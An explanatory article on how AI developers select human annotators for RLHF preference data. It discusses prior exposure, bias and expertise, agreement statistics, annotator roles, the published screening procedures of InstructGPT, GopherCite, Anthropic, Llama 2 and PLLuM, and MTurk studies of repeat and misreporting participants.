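# Screening human annotators for prior exposure, bias and expertise in preference data collection

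## What preference annotators do, and what "exposed", "biased" and "expert" mean

Preference data record which of two or more outputs a person judged better. AI developers use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to test whether one version of a model is better than another. The people who make the judgements are called annotators or, in some sources, labelers, raters or crowdworkers. Before collecting data, a developer has to decide who may judge. This depends on what a person has already seen (prior exposure), whether something irrelevant skews their judgements (bias), and whether they know enough to judge well (expertise).

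Suppose a company building a medical chatbot asks a nurse to compare two of the chatbot's answers to a parent's question about how much paracetamol a feverish child can have. She read both answers a week ago on a colleague's phone. Whether the company should use her judgement depends partly on how it plans to do so.

### From a choice to a training signal

Her click is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people's recorded judgements favour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer by giving each answer a single score. Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward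 model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The nurse takes part only in the middle step. Her screen might offer a five-point scale running from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but kept only the preferred answer and not the strength of the preference. Lambert points out that the answer she chooses need not be correct. If both answers give the wrong dose, she can pick the less dangerous one, and her choice can still be used to train the reward model.

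The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Write r_i for the score of answer i and r_j for the score of answer j. Then

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B has a score of 1, the difference is 1, so the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Adding ten to both scores would not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

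Fitting a reward model means working backwards from choices to scores. For each recorded choice the developer computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the nurse chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training shifts the scores to make the average penalty small. If 73 of 100 annotators chose A, the two scores would settle about 1 apart. (Real projects rarely have a hundred judgements on one item. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, put the typical number in large annotation projects at around three, so the reward model has to pool what it learns across similar pairs.)

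This formula doesn't record who made the choice or why. If A and B are equally good but B is longer, and 73% of annotators pick B out of habit, the fitted reward model scores B a full point higher, and the last step of RLHF trains the chatbot to be long-winded. Carelessness does less harm, because it shrinks the gap in scores without putting the worse answer ahead. If annotators who would pick the better answer 73% of the time instead flip a coin on half the pairs, their rate drops to about 62% and the gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.47. Collecting more labels averages out the coin-flipping, but not a bias that most annotators share. Statisticians can add a term for an annotator's bias, but the standard formula has none.

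Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs, and many use AI models to supply some of the judgements, but human annotators are still needed. According to Lambert, academic work finds that AI-generated preference data performs about as well as human data, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those laboratories knows what mix of human and AI data they use.

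### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel judgements agree. Validity is how well the labels measure what the developer wants to measure. Developers can calculate reliability from the labels alone, but to assess validity they need something outside the labels, such as a trusted answer.

The most common measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Say two nurses compare the same 100 pairs, and the developer notes whether each of them preferred the longer or the shorter answer:

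| | Second nurse: longer | Second nurse: shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse: longer | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| First nurse: shorter | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two nurses agree on 80 of the 100 pairs, so the observed agreement P_o is 0.80. But each nurse picks the longer answer 60% of the time, and two people who did that at random would have an expected agreement P_e of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e) = 0.28/0.48, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

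Kappa can be low even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly every label is the same. In the human checks behind *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs on one criterion and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because two people who accept almost everything would agree that often by chance. The labels could still be excellent, but the single disagreement gives no evidence that the annotators can pick out the same bad pairs.

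If the two nurses in the table instead agreed on all 100 pairs, both preferring the longer answer in 60 and the shorter in 40, kappa would be 1. But if both had trained at a hospital whose guideline gave a dose that doctors have since lowered, and both chose the answer with the old dose in 30 of the pairs, 30 of their labels would be wrong despite the perfect agreement. Hiring ten more nurses from the same hospital would make the data look even more reliable. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) warns that uniform groups of experts can reach high agreement while amplifying a bias they share. Guidelines that are too simple can have the same effect.

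Low agreement is also ambiguous. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, describes an earlier language-model project in which the researchers and their hired annotators agreed on 46% of the labels in a summarization task. On a small subset of the tasks, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so the 46% figure isn't clear evidence of poor work by the annotators.

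Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate the sources of such disagreement. They start from classical test theory, the statistics of exam and questionnaire scores, which defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in the true scores. They then split the error in a label into parts due to the item, stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing states such as tiredness. They tested this on 500 items in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Error varied most between items (standard deviation 0.74 on the model's scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between rounds of labelling (0.22).

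Four annotators are very few to estimate a spread from, and sentence logic is a very different subject from paracetamol dosing. Still, the result is a reason not to expect too much of screening, since choosing different people won't fix a pair that everybody finds confusing. For this analysis, Chew and colleagues also defined an error as a departure from the consensus label, so a mistake that all four annotators shared would have passed as correct, like the nurses' old dose.

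### Five kinds of prior exposure

Kaufmann and colleagues list prior exposure, next to fatigue and distraction, among the things that go missing when researchers test RLHF with simulated annotators. The phrase covers several different situations. For the nurse, they could look like this:

- Exposure to the item: she read these same two answers last week.
- Exposure to the kind of task: she has spent six months comparing chatbot answers for another company.
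- Exposure to the AI system: she uses this chatbot on night shifts and recognises its style.
- Exposure to the purpose of the study: a recruiter told her that the company hopes its new version will win.
- Exposure to other people's labels: she knows that a senior doctor preferred the second answer.

A naive annotator lacks the kind of exposure in question, so the same nurse can be naive in one respect and experienced in another. Each kind of exposure could make her a better or worse judge. After reading the answers a week ago, she may have looked up the dose, which would improve her judgment, or she may now like the first answer simply because it feels familiar. Six months of comparing answers may have taught her to spot made-up references, or to click through the task quickly.

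Annotators also gain exposure as they work. Eckman and colleagues report research in which the order of the items changed the labels, and they describe how a judgement can drift towards or away from the previous item. The nurse is no longer new to the task by her second comparison. Eckman and colleagues also sensibly recommend that annotators pass a set of gold items, which have trusted answers, before they start. A project that follows this advice deliberately exposes people to the kind of task before it records any labels, so a rule against every form of exposure would disqualify everyone the developer had trained.

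Seeing other people's labels is perhaps the most obvious kind of exposure to worry about, and seeing a machine's suggestion is similar. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a table of a company's carbon emissions. The correct figure for 2020 is 533, an AI has suggested 523, and the annotator has to say whether the suggestion is right. They warn that this set-up can lead to automation bias, a tendency to go along with the machine. A nurse who knows the senior doctor's choice is in a similar position, though deference to a doctor may work differently from deference to software.

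### Two rules for admitting annotators

One screening rule excludes people for what they have seen. The developer decides which kind of exposure matters, asks applicants about it or checks the records, and turns away anyone who has it. Under this rule, the developer rejects the nurse as soon as she mentions her colleague's phone, regardless of how well she would have judged.

The other rule admits informed people unless their answers show bias or they lack competence. Under this rule, the nurse takes a test. Some test pairs are gold items, such as one answer with a safe dose and one with a dangerous dose. Others test for bias with two answers that have the same medical content, where one is padded to twice the length or is already familiar to her. If she gets the doses right and shows no consistent preference for the padded or familiar answers, she may judge.

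The first rule is easy to apply, and a developer doesn't need to know the right answers to use it. But it often relies on people remembering and admitting what they have seen. The second rule takes more work, because somebody has to write the test items and vouch for the answers, and it can only catch the biases they thought to test for. A test with only a few items will also flag some careful people by chance and miss some biased ones.

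Neither rule gives weight to self-reported impartiality, a person's own statement that they can judge fairly. If the nurse says last week's reading won't affect her, the first rule still excludes her and the second still requires her to take the test.

### Why screening for one property leaves the others open

Exposure, bias and expertise can occur in any combination. Four possible applicants show how far apart the two rules can land, taking exposure here to mean exposure to the item:

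| Applicant | Exposed | Biased | Expert | Rule against exposure | Rule against bias and incompetence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse who read both answers and then checked the dose | Yes | No | Yes | Excluded | Admitted |
| Nurse who read both answers and now favours the familiar one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Excluded | Excluded |
| Nurse new to the chatbot who favours long answers | No | Yes | Yes | Admitted | Excluded |
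| Teacher new to the chatbot, with no lean and no medical knowledge | No | No | No | Admitted | Excluded |

The rules give the same result for one of the four applicants. A developer could add a test of medical knowledge to the first rule, which would exclude the teacher but still admit the nurse who prefers long answers.

Screening for exposure can remove very little bias, even when exposure and bias are correlated. They may be correlated in some projects, and that is a question for experiments. Suppose 100 people apply and 40 of them have seen the material. Of those 40, 12 (30%) show a bias, compared with 12 (20%) of the other 60. Excluding all the exposed applicants lowers the share of biased annotators from 24% to 20%, but it also rejects 28 people who had no bias. The exclusion does more harm if exposed applicants are also more likely to be experts, which seems likely for a medical chatbot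 that nurses use at work. If 30 of the 40 exposed applicants are nurses and only 15 of the other 60 are, the same exclusion cuts the share of nurses from 45% to 25%.

Bias and lack of expertise are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same labels. The model of Chew and colleagues counts both as stable tendencies of the annotator. In one of their examples, an annotator without medical knowledge labels as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, and does so again in a second round. Someone with a grudge against the supplement industry might give the same two answers. Repeating the question can't separate these annotators, because both answer consistently. Separating them takes other items, such as a medical claim unrelated to supplements, which the first annotator would probably still struggle with and the second would label correctly. Training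 might help the first annotator but probably wouldn't help the second.

A bias is a systematic lean towards a feature that *should not* affect the judgement, so somebody has to decide which features those are. Padding is an easy case, but warmth is harder. If the nurse consistently prefers the answer that calms the parent down, that could be a bias in a test of medical accuracy and the right response in a test of what worried parents need. Validity also depends on what the developer wants the labels to stand for. Coyne (2026) complains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the literature gives annotators several different roles, usually without defending them or even telling them apart. Until the developer has picked one, nobody can say whether the nurse's preference for warm answers should count against her.

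## Deciding what the labels should represent, and how developers have chosen annotators

Coyne distinguishes three reasons for wanting an annotator's judgement, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Developers with different reasons should end up hiring different people.

### Three roles for an annotator

Under extension, the annotator stands in for the system's designers, who have their own views but no time to judge 100,000 pairs, so she should answer as they would. If they think she got a pair wrong, they can overrule her, because her label was only meant to match the one they would have given.

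When designers treat labels as evidence, an annotator's label tells them something they didn't know. It may concern a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's views, such as whether most parents would find a reply patronising. Designers who ignored a label just because they disagreed with it would be ignoring a reason to change their minds.

When annotators serve as an authority, they help decide how the system should behave because of who they are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A lone annotator has no such authority, but Coyne argues that a group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to give their decisions weight. He admits that developers seldom agree to this explicitly.

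The selection rules in the table come from Coyne's paper. The column on exposure and the use of surveys and reference works as checks are additions.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the labels | Exposure most likely to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own labels | Training for another company with different rules |
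| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Compare with a trusted reference work; measure agreement | Other annotators' labels |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Compare with a survey of the community | Anything that makes annotators unlike the community |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Ask whether the selection and the vote were fair | Pressure from the designers |

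Agreement between annotators is a reasonable check when there is one right answer, but a poor one for a sample of the public, since a divided public should produce divided labels. Coyne also treats testing annotators on gold items as a clear sign of extension, which seems too hasty. He has in mind answers that the designers wrote, but if the answers come from a national dosing guide, the test shows whether an annotator can supply evidence about doses.

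Seeing other people's labels is especially harmful when labels are meant to be evidence, because much of the value of a second opinion comes from its independence. Suppose three nurses each judge doses correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If two of them copy the third, the majority is right only 70% of the time, but the labels look better than before because the nurses always agree. When labels are meant to be an extension of the designers' judgment, showing annotators the designers' labels is a normal part of training.

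Some combinations of annotator roles don't work. A developer can't claim that a panel speaks for the public and then remove members who disagree with the designers. The extension and evidence roles also usually conflict, though Coyne makes an exception for designers who only want to get the facts right. Those designers should choose annotators who know the facts, even if the annotators think differently from the designers.

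### A drug dose, a company policy, an insult and a poem

When annotators check a dose of paracetamol, their labels are clearly evidence about a fact, and medication dosage is one of Coyne's examples. A chatbot's designers usually know no more about doses than the annotators do. If the designers screened nurses for agreement with their own guesses, they would keep the nurses who shared their mistakes. The nurse who read the answers last week and then looked up the dose would be useful here.

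Applying a company policy calls for extension, where annotators apply the company's judgment instead of their own. If a company decides that its chatbot must never recommend a particular brand of medicine, an annotator who finds the rule silly should still mark down an answer that recommends one. Public opinion of the rule is irrelevant to her label, and months of experience with the policy should make her better at the job.

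In Coyne's view, offensiveness is different because community standards settle it. If 30% of a community would find a phrase offensive, the best label is 30%, but a majority vote would label the phrase "not offensive". A small sample could also miss the objection entirely. With three annotators per item, which Eckman and colleagues describe as typical, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that none of them would find the phrase offensive.

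Coyne doesn't discuss poems, and his scheme is less definite about them. The nearest example in his paper is tone, which he assigns mainly to extension, partly because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. But a company that wants poems its users will enjoy needs evidence about those users' tastes. A company that thinks trained readers can recognise a better poem might hire poets, and would then be treating poetic quality as a fact. Coyne's test is whether a standard exists independently of what anyone believes, and people have long disagreed about whether poetry has one.

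A single answer can raise several of these issues. The reply about the feverish child contains a dose, has to follow company policy and takes a tone that some parents may dislike. Coyne recommends splitting such judgements into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators and checks. He acknowledges that this costs more and that somebody still has to decide how much a friendly tone should count against a correct dose.

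### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues had already drawn a related distinction for language data in general. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, and their disagreements are part of what the developer wants to learn. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a single belief that the guidelines set out, so a disagreement means an annotator made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap.

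They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

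| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, but works for more than two annotators. Annotators were randomly assigned to groups, so the detailed guidelines are the likely cause of the gap between 0.15 and 0.78. A developer that rejects applicants for low agreement may therefore be rejecting them because of a problem with its own instructions. The experiment shows that people could apply the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines defined hate speech well.

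Extension is close to prescriptive annotation. Surveys of a community's views are descriptive, and authority mostly is too. The drug dose example doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the nurse should use her own knowledge but a disagreement about the dose is still an error. The two schemes can also classify a real project differently. Coyne classifies a 2022 DeepMind project as evidence because annotators looked for violations of rules such as "Do not offer financial advice", but DeepMind chose those rules, and applying them looks a lot like prescriptive annotation.

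Researchers also disagree about whether annotators need to be diverse. Coyne thinks concerns about whether the pool is diverse or representative are misplaced under extension, since the aim is to reproduce the designers' judgements. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group even for prescriptive work, because no guidelines cover every case and annotators fill the gaps with their own views. Coyne's position holds only if the designers want those gaps filled with their own assumptions. A company that wants to discover those assumptions instead has a reason to hire people who don't share them.

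The main obstacle to descriptive work is scale. Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. They cite one study that recruited 641 people and could cover only 15 examples.

### InstructGPT and its unscreened comparison group

The early OpenAI projects effectively followed the extension model, though they did not use the term. Coyne notes that in one 2019 project, the researchers explained the task through instructions and about 100 comparisons that they supplied themselves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) were unusually frank that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and by proxy to OpenAI's.

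Their model was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with RLHF. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and selected them on four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
- agreement with the researchers on how to rank several outputs
- the quality of the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7
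- their own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the writing, and made the final choice subjectively. They wanted a team that could recognise sensitive content about many groups, but for legal reasons couldn't hire by demographic characteristics, so for the last criterion they had applicants assess their own ability to recognise it. Coyne finds this self-assessment out of place in a project built on extension. It also relied on applicants to judge their own competence accurately.

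A 75% cutoff for rankings is strict, given that the contractors who passed agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, pairs of researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons. Luck would also affect the results of a short test. If applicants had to match the researchers on at least 38 of 50 pairs, someone whose long-run agreement rate is 80% would fail about 19% of the time, while someone with a rate of 73% would pass about 38% of the time. So it was sensible to keep the cutoffs soft, even though that left more to the researchers' discretion.

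Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group, without a screening test, from the same vendors. These "held-out" labelers produced none of the training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the screened group. The unscreened group's agreement was higher by 4.7 points, more than twice the combined margin of error of about 2 points.

The main labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons (±3), and in 71% (±4) when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the main group. Their results are reported as win rates against an intermediate model, and every InstructGPT model had a much higher win rate than GPT-3.

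The comparison can't show that the screen was useless. OpenAI never trained a model on the unscreened group's labels, so nobody knows whether such a model would have been worse, and the researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random. Higher agreement could also have a bad cause, such as a shared habit of choosing the longer answer. Annotators selected for their sensitivity to different groups of people might disagree more because they notice more.

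The comparison shows that people who hadn't passed the screen also preferred the model trained on screened annotators' labels to GPT-3. But GPT-3 was a weak baseline. It often failed to follow instructions at all, and most people could probably see the difference. Comparing two similar models, one trained on labels from screened annotators and the other on labels from unscreened annotators, would be much more informative.

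Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well preferences carry over from some labelers to others. They split their own labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tried to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for the groups used in training. This suggests that the reward models hadn't just learned a few individuals' quirks. The test doesn't measure the screen's effect, because the project's own labelers were on both sides of the split.

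### Agreement at DeepMind, conversation at Anthropic, exams at Meta

DeepMind selected annotators more strictly in the same year. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system that answers questions and supports each answer with a quotation from a document found through Google Search. Paid contractors judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the answer they preferred. The researchers compared these preferences with their own, without involving outside experts, and kept the contractors who agreed with them on 85% of a quality-check set. All the training data came from these "super raters".

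Under GopherCite's instructions, raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. But the quotation had to be enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, so they weren't supposed to use their own knowledge to make up for a weak quotation. This lets informed people judge answers while limiting how they use what they know, provided that they can set it aside.

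The outcome also shows that raters' agreement with the researchers isn't enough to make a model more truthful. Training made GopherCite's answers better supported but didn't improve its performance on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The researchers explained that a document can support a false claim. Even raters who applied the instructions perfectly would have been measuring support rather than truth.

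By contrast, in a 2022 Anthropic project that Coyne classifies as evidence, Bai and colleagues didn't filter crowdworkers by agreement or label quality, apart from banning a few whose data was very poor. They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the chatbot, and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as worthwhile as a smaller one with more checks.

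*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of public documents about six series of language models, reports that most of these workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and held its "Master" qualification, which goes to people with a strong record there. Anthropic screened the most prolific of them. A rule favouring naive annotators would have favoured less experienced workers instead.

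Ignoring agreement makes sense if the developer wants people's own interpretations. Testing annotators on conversation is harder to defend, because someone who converses well may still judge answers poorly. For example, a person can ask inventive questions about tax law and still prefer the more confidently worded of two wrong answers. Coyne also points out that Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers in a Slack channel, which made their judgements less independent.

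According to Chalkidis, Meta's tests for Llama 2, released in 2023, covered grammar, reading comprehension, writing style and sensitive topics. Applicants also graded answers to given prompts and wrote answers of their own. Meta wanted to know whether they understood its guidelines and shared its idea of quality, which again looks like extension. However, Meta described these tests in connection with the people who wrote example answers, so it isn't clear whether the annotators behind its roughly 1.4 million comparisons also had to pass them.

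### PLLuM: gold-standard tests and a calibration round

*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of how a developer chose its annotators. It describes a publicly funded project in which a consortium of six research institutions built a family of open Polish language models. Annotation began in September 2024. About 40% of the annotators worked inside the consortium, and the rest came through an outside contractor.

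The consortium received 70 applications for the external jobs. Candidates rated chatbot answers from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, safety, fairness and language quality. They also corrected flawed answers, wrote better ones where the chatbot had failed and briefly justified their low ratings. The project chose people whose ratings were consistent with gold-standard evaluations, whose justifications were clear and who showed some awareness of the subject.

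The written justifications are probably the best idea in this procedure, because a one-sentence explanation might help to tell bias from ignorance, which a low rating alone can't do.

Everyone then labeled 100 gold items in a calibration round. They received individual reports on their mistakes and discussed difficult cases as a group. Only those whose labels agreed closely enough with the experts' could start on live data. During the project, senior reviewers checked for problems such as extreme ratings, inconsistent judgements or fatigue.

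PLLuM's developers hid which model had written each answer and shuffled the answers, so that what annotators knew about a model wouldn't affect the scores. They didn't exclude anyone for having this knowledge. Many of the annotators were insiders, and a rule against knowing the system would have excluded them. An experienced annotator may still recognise a model's style even when its name is hidden.

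PLLuM's handling of controversial topics is more debatable. The project sent all controversial, toxic or adversarial prompts to trained staff at NASK, a research institute and one of the six institutions. This protected outside annotators from distressing material and gave the work to people with ethical and legal knowledge. But the controversial prompts included questions about Polish history, economics and international relations. Coyne would give political controversies to a representative sample of the public, and the staff of one institute are far from representative. PLLuM could have kept the toxic prompts in-house and still given the political ones to a wider panel.

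### From generalists to specialists

Röttger and colleagues noted in 2021 that dataset builders were increasingly choosing annotators with relevant experience over untrained crowdworkers. One reason was that long guidelines take training to apply. The paper's examples were mostly about hate speech and abuse, not preference data.

Chatbot developers have another reason to want specialists, because generalists leave gaps in the data. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their labelers to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge. PLLuM's annotators could discard answers that required specialist knowledge, and the project capped discards at 40% for ranking tasks. Such skipping removes specialist topics disproportionately. If 100 of 1,000 prompts are medical and annotators skip half of those but none of the rest, the medical share of the data falls from 10% to about 5%. Specialists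 would fill that gap, whether or not they also label more accurately.

How far the largest companies have moved in this direction is much less clear. Chalkidis covered documents up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, both from 2025, and found no details of how recent projects selected their annotators. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says that it uses data-work platforms, which recruit and manage the workers. It lists tasks such as choosing the preferred output and probing for safety weaknesses, but these don't show what expertise the workers have.

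Chalkidis also reports that model-generated material now makes up most of the training data for some model series. Developers might save their human annotators for questions that models can't yet judge well, which would favour specialists. This is plausible, but the documents in the survey don't confirm it.

### What the published screens miss

None of the selection criteria described for these five projects concerns what applicants had already seen. Developers who want annotators to think like them have little reason to look for people without prior exposure. Several projects added exposure after hiring. OpenAI's labelers worked full time on the task and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. PLLuM's calibration round showed people where they had disagreed with the experts.

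The screens test for bias mostly by accident. An applicant with a strong bias will often disagree with the researchers, as long as the researchers don't share it and the test items bring it out. Suppose the researchers preferred the longer answer in 80 of 100 test pairs. An applicant who always picked the longer answer, without reading either, would score 80%, which is above OpenAI's 75% cutoff for rankings but below DeepMind's 85%. If the researchers had preferred the longer answer in only 50 pairs, the same applicant would score 50% and fail both. An agreement test can therefore catch a preference for length only if the test pairs are balanced so that the longer answer is the preferred one about half the time. OpenAI's questions on sensitive speech and PLLuM's ratings for fairness were more deliberate attempts to find people who overlook certain harms, but neither tested for bias toward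 irrelevant features such as length or familiarity.

Outsiders can examine these weaknesses only because the developers published their procedures. Chalkidis graded the quality of the public information on ten questions, including how developers hired, selected and prepared annotators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave good information about their early projects and far less, or none, about later ones. Google says that it considers diversity for certain data work on Gemini, but doesn't make clear whether this includes preference labels. Chalkidis found nothing on how annotators were selected for Google's Gemma models or Alibaba's Qwen. The public documents don't show whether any of these companies now tests every annotator for a preference for long answers or has stopped testing annotators altogether.

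## Screening out people who have seen the task before

Psychologists have worried about prior exposure longer than AI developers have, because many of their experiments only work on people who don't know the trick. Much of their evidence on prior exposure comes from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where researchers post short paid tasks and workers choose which ones to do.

Even on a large marketplace, the same people keep taking part in studies. A group of psychologists pooled the records of 132 academic studies on MTurk and found that just 7,498 workers had completed 16,408 tasks. The busiest 1% had done 11% of the tasks, and the busiest 10% had done 41%. Few researchers seemed to have noticed, since only seven of the 182 who said they used MTurk listed repeat participants as a possible concern. Preference annotation involves far more repetition, because a project like InstructGPT gets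 all its comparisons from a few dozen people.

### Exclusion lists

Researchers can start with the platform's own records. On MTurk, a researcher can create a permission that gives a value of 1 to any worker who asks for it, and admit only workers with a 1. When someone finishes the study, the researcher changes their value to 2, which excludes them from every later study that requires a 1. Laboratories can also share lists of worker IDs and exclude each other's participants.

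This method doesn't rely on anyone's memory or honesty, but it only covers exposure that somebody recorded. No list would show that a nurse had read two chatbot answers on a colleague's phone. Boyes points out in *Brain power* (2016) that people can belong to several participant pools, or hear about research materials from courses, other participants or the media. Workers with second accounts seem to be a smaller problem. About 2.5% of MTurk workers share an internet address with another worker, and some of those live in the same household.

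Requiring workers to request permission for a task also affects who takes part. In one test, 82% of workers who already had permission for a batch of tasks took it, while only 9% took a near-identical batch for which they had to request permission. The busiest workers were especially likely to avoid the request. This requirement suits a psychologist who wants fresh participants, but a developer who wants practised annotators could lose them.

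### Recruiting newcomers

Another approach is to recruit people who are new to the platform. Researchers usually do the opposite and require at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rating. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) report in *Tapped out or barely tapped?* that the first requirement alone excludes about 35% of MTurk workers. But when they dropped both requirements and opened a study to everyone, only seven of the roughly 250 people they recruited had done fewer than 100 tasks.

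They therefore set a maximum instead, admitting only workers who had completed fewer than 50 tasks. They compared these newcomers with a standard sample in two studies. The first had 758 participants, including the open sample, and the second had 302. Everyone completed a short reasoning test and three classic experiments, then said whether they had seen each one before.

| Share who had seen the task | Standard, first study | Newcomers, first study | Standard, second study | Newcomers, second study |
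|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 75.0% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 20.5% |
| Trolley dilemma | 63.8% | 14.0% | 75.5% | 9.9% |
| Disease-outbreak problem | 32.3% | 2.3% | 45.0% | 2.0% |
| Height of Mount Everest | 5.6% | 3.1% | 13.9% | 3.3% |

People new to the platform were much more likely to be naive, but not all of them were. The newcomers' work was mostly good. In the first study, 78.6% of them passed all four attention checks, compared with 81.2% of the standard sample. The gap was wider in the second study, where 78.8% of newcomers passed, compared with 90.7% of the standard sample.

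Only one of the three experiments, the trolley dilemma, gave a clearly different result among newcomers than in the standard sample. It asks whether people would sacrifice one person to save five, either by diverting a runaway trolley or by pushing a bystander in front of it. More people accept diverting the trolley. In the first study, the gap in acceptance between the two versions was 73.5 percentage points among newcomers and 48.4 in the standard sample. In the second study, the gaps were 61.4 and 48.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

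The groups differed in religion and politics as well as exposure. In the first study, 54% of the newcomers were Christian and 31% were Democrats, compared with 38% and 48% of the standard sample. Either difference might affect how people answer a moral question. A developer who recruits only newcomers therefore also changes whose preferences it collects, which matters a lot if the labels are supposed to represent a community.

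Market-research panels are another source of people who are new to a task. In a comparison of MTurk with Prime Panels, a service that combines several such panels, 61% of the MTurk workers had seen the trolley dilemma, compared with only 11% of the Prime Panels recruits who passed a four-question check of basic English. Of the 782 Prime Panels recruits, 32% failed that check, compared with 6% of the MTurk workers.

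The trolley gap was 58 points among recruits who passed the check, 48 among MTurk workers, and 42 among recruits who failed. Choosing people for naivety alone would have combined the groups with the largest and smallest gaps. When the researchers dropped the MTurk workers who already knew the dilemma, the difference between MTurk workers and recruits who passed was no longer statistically significant, so prior exposure probably explains part of it. The disease and Everest experiments showed no significant difference between those two groups.

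### Asking people what they have seen

The cheapest method is to ask annotators whether they have seen the task before, as courts ask jurors whether they have read about a case. One problem is that people forget. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015) invited people back to repeat the same tasks, so they knew who had taken part before. Asking still failed to identify everyone and, according to Boyes, even missed some of the people whose behaviour had changed a lot.

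People also lie when the answer decides whether they get paid. Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, first asked 1,108 MTurk workers about themselves in surveys where nothing depended on the answers. Later they offered the same workers paid studies open only to certain people, such as kayak owners, and checked who had changed their answers. For most of the requirements, they also asked the question again without using it to screen anyone.

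| Requirement | Met it in the first surveys | Had changed their answer, among those admitted | Changed their answer when nothing depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% | Not tested |
| Is female | 49% | 25% | 0% |
| Was raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | Not tested |
| Is 50 or older | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |

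The last column makes it hard to blame forgetfulness or careless clicking. Hardly anyone changed their answer unless there was money in it.

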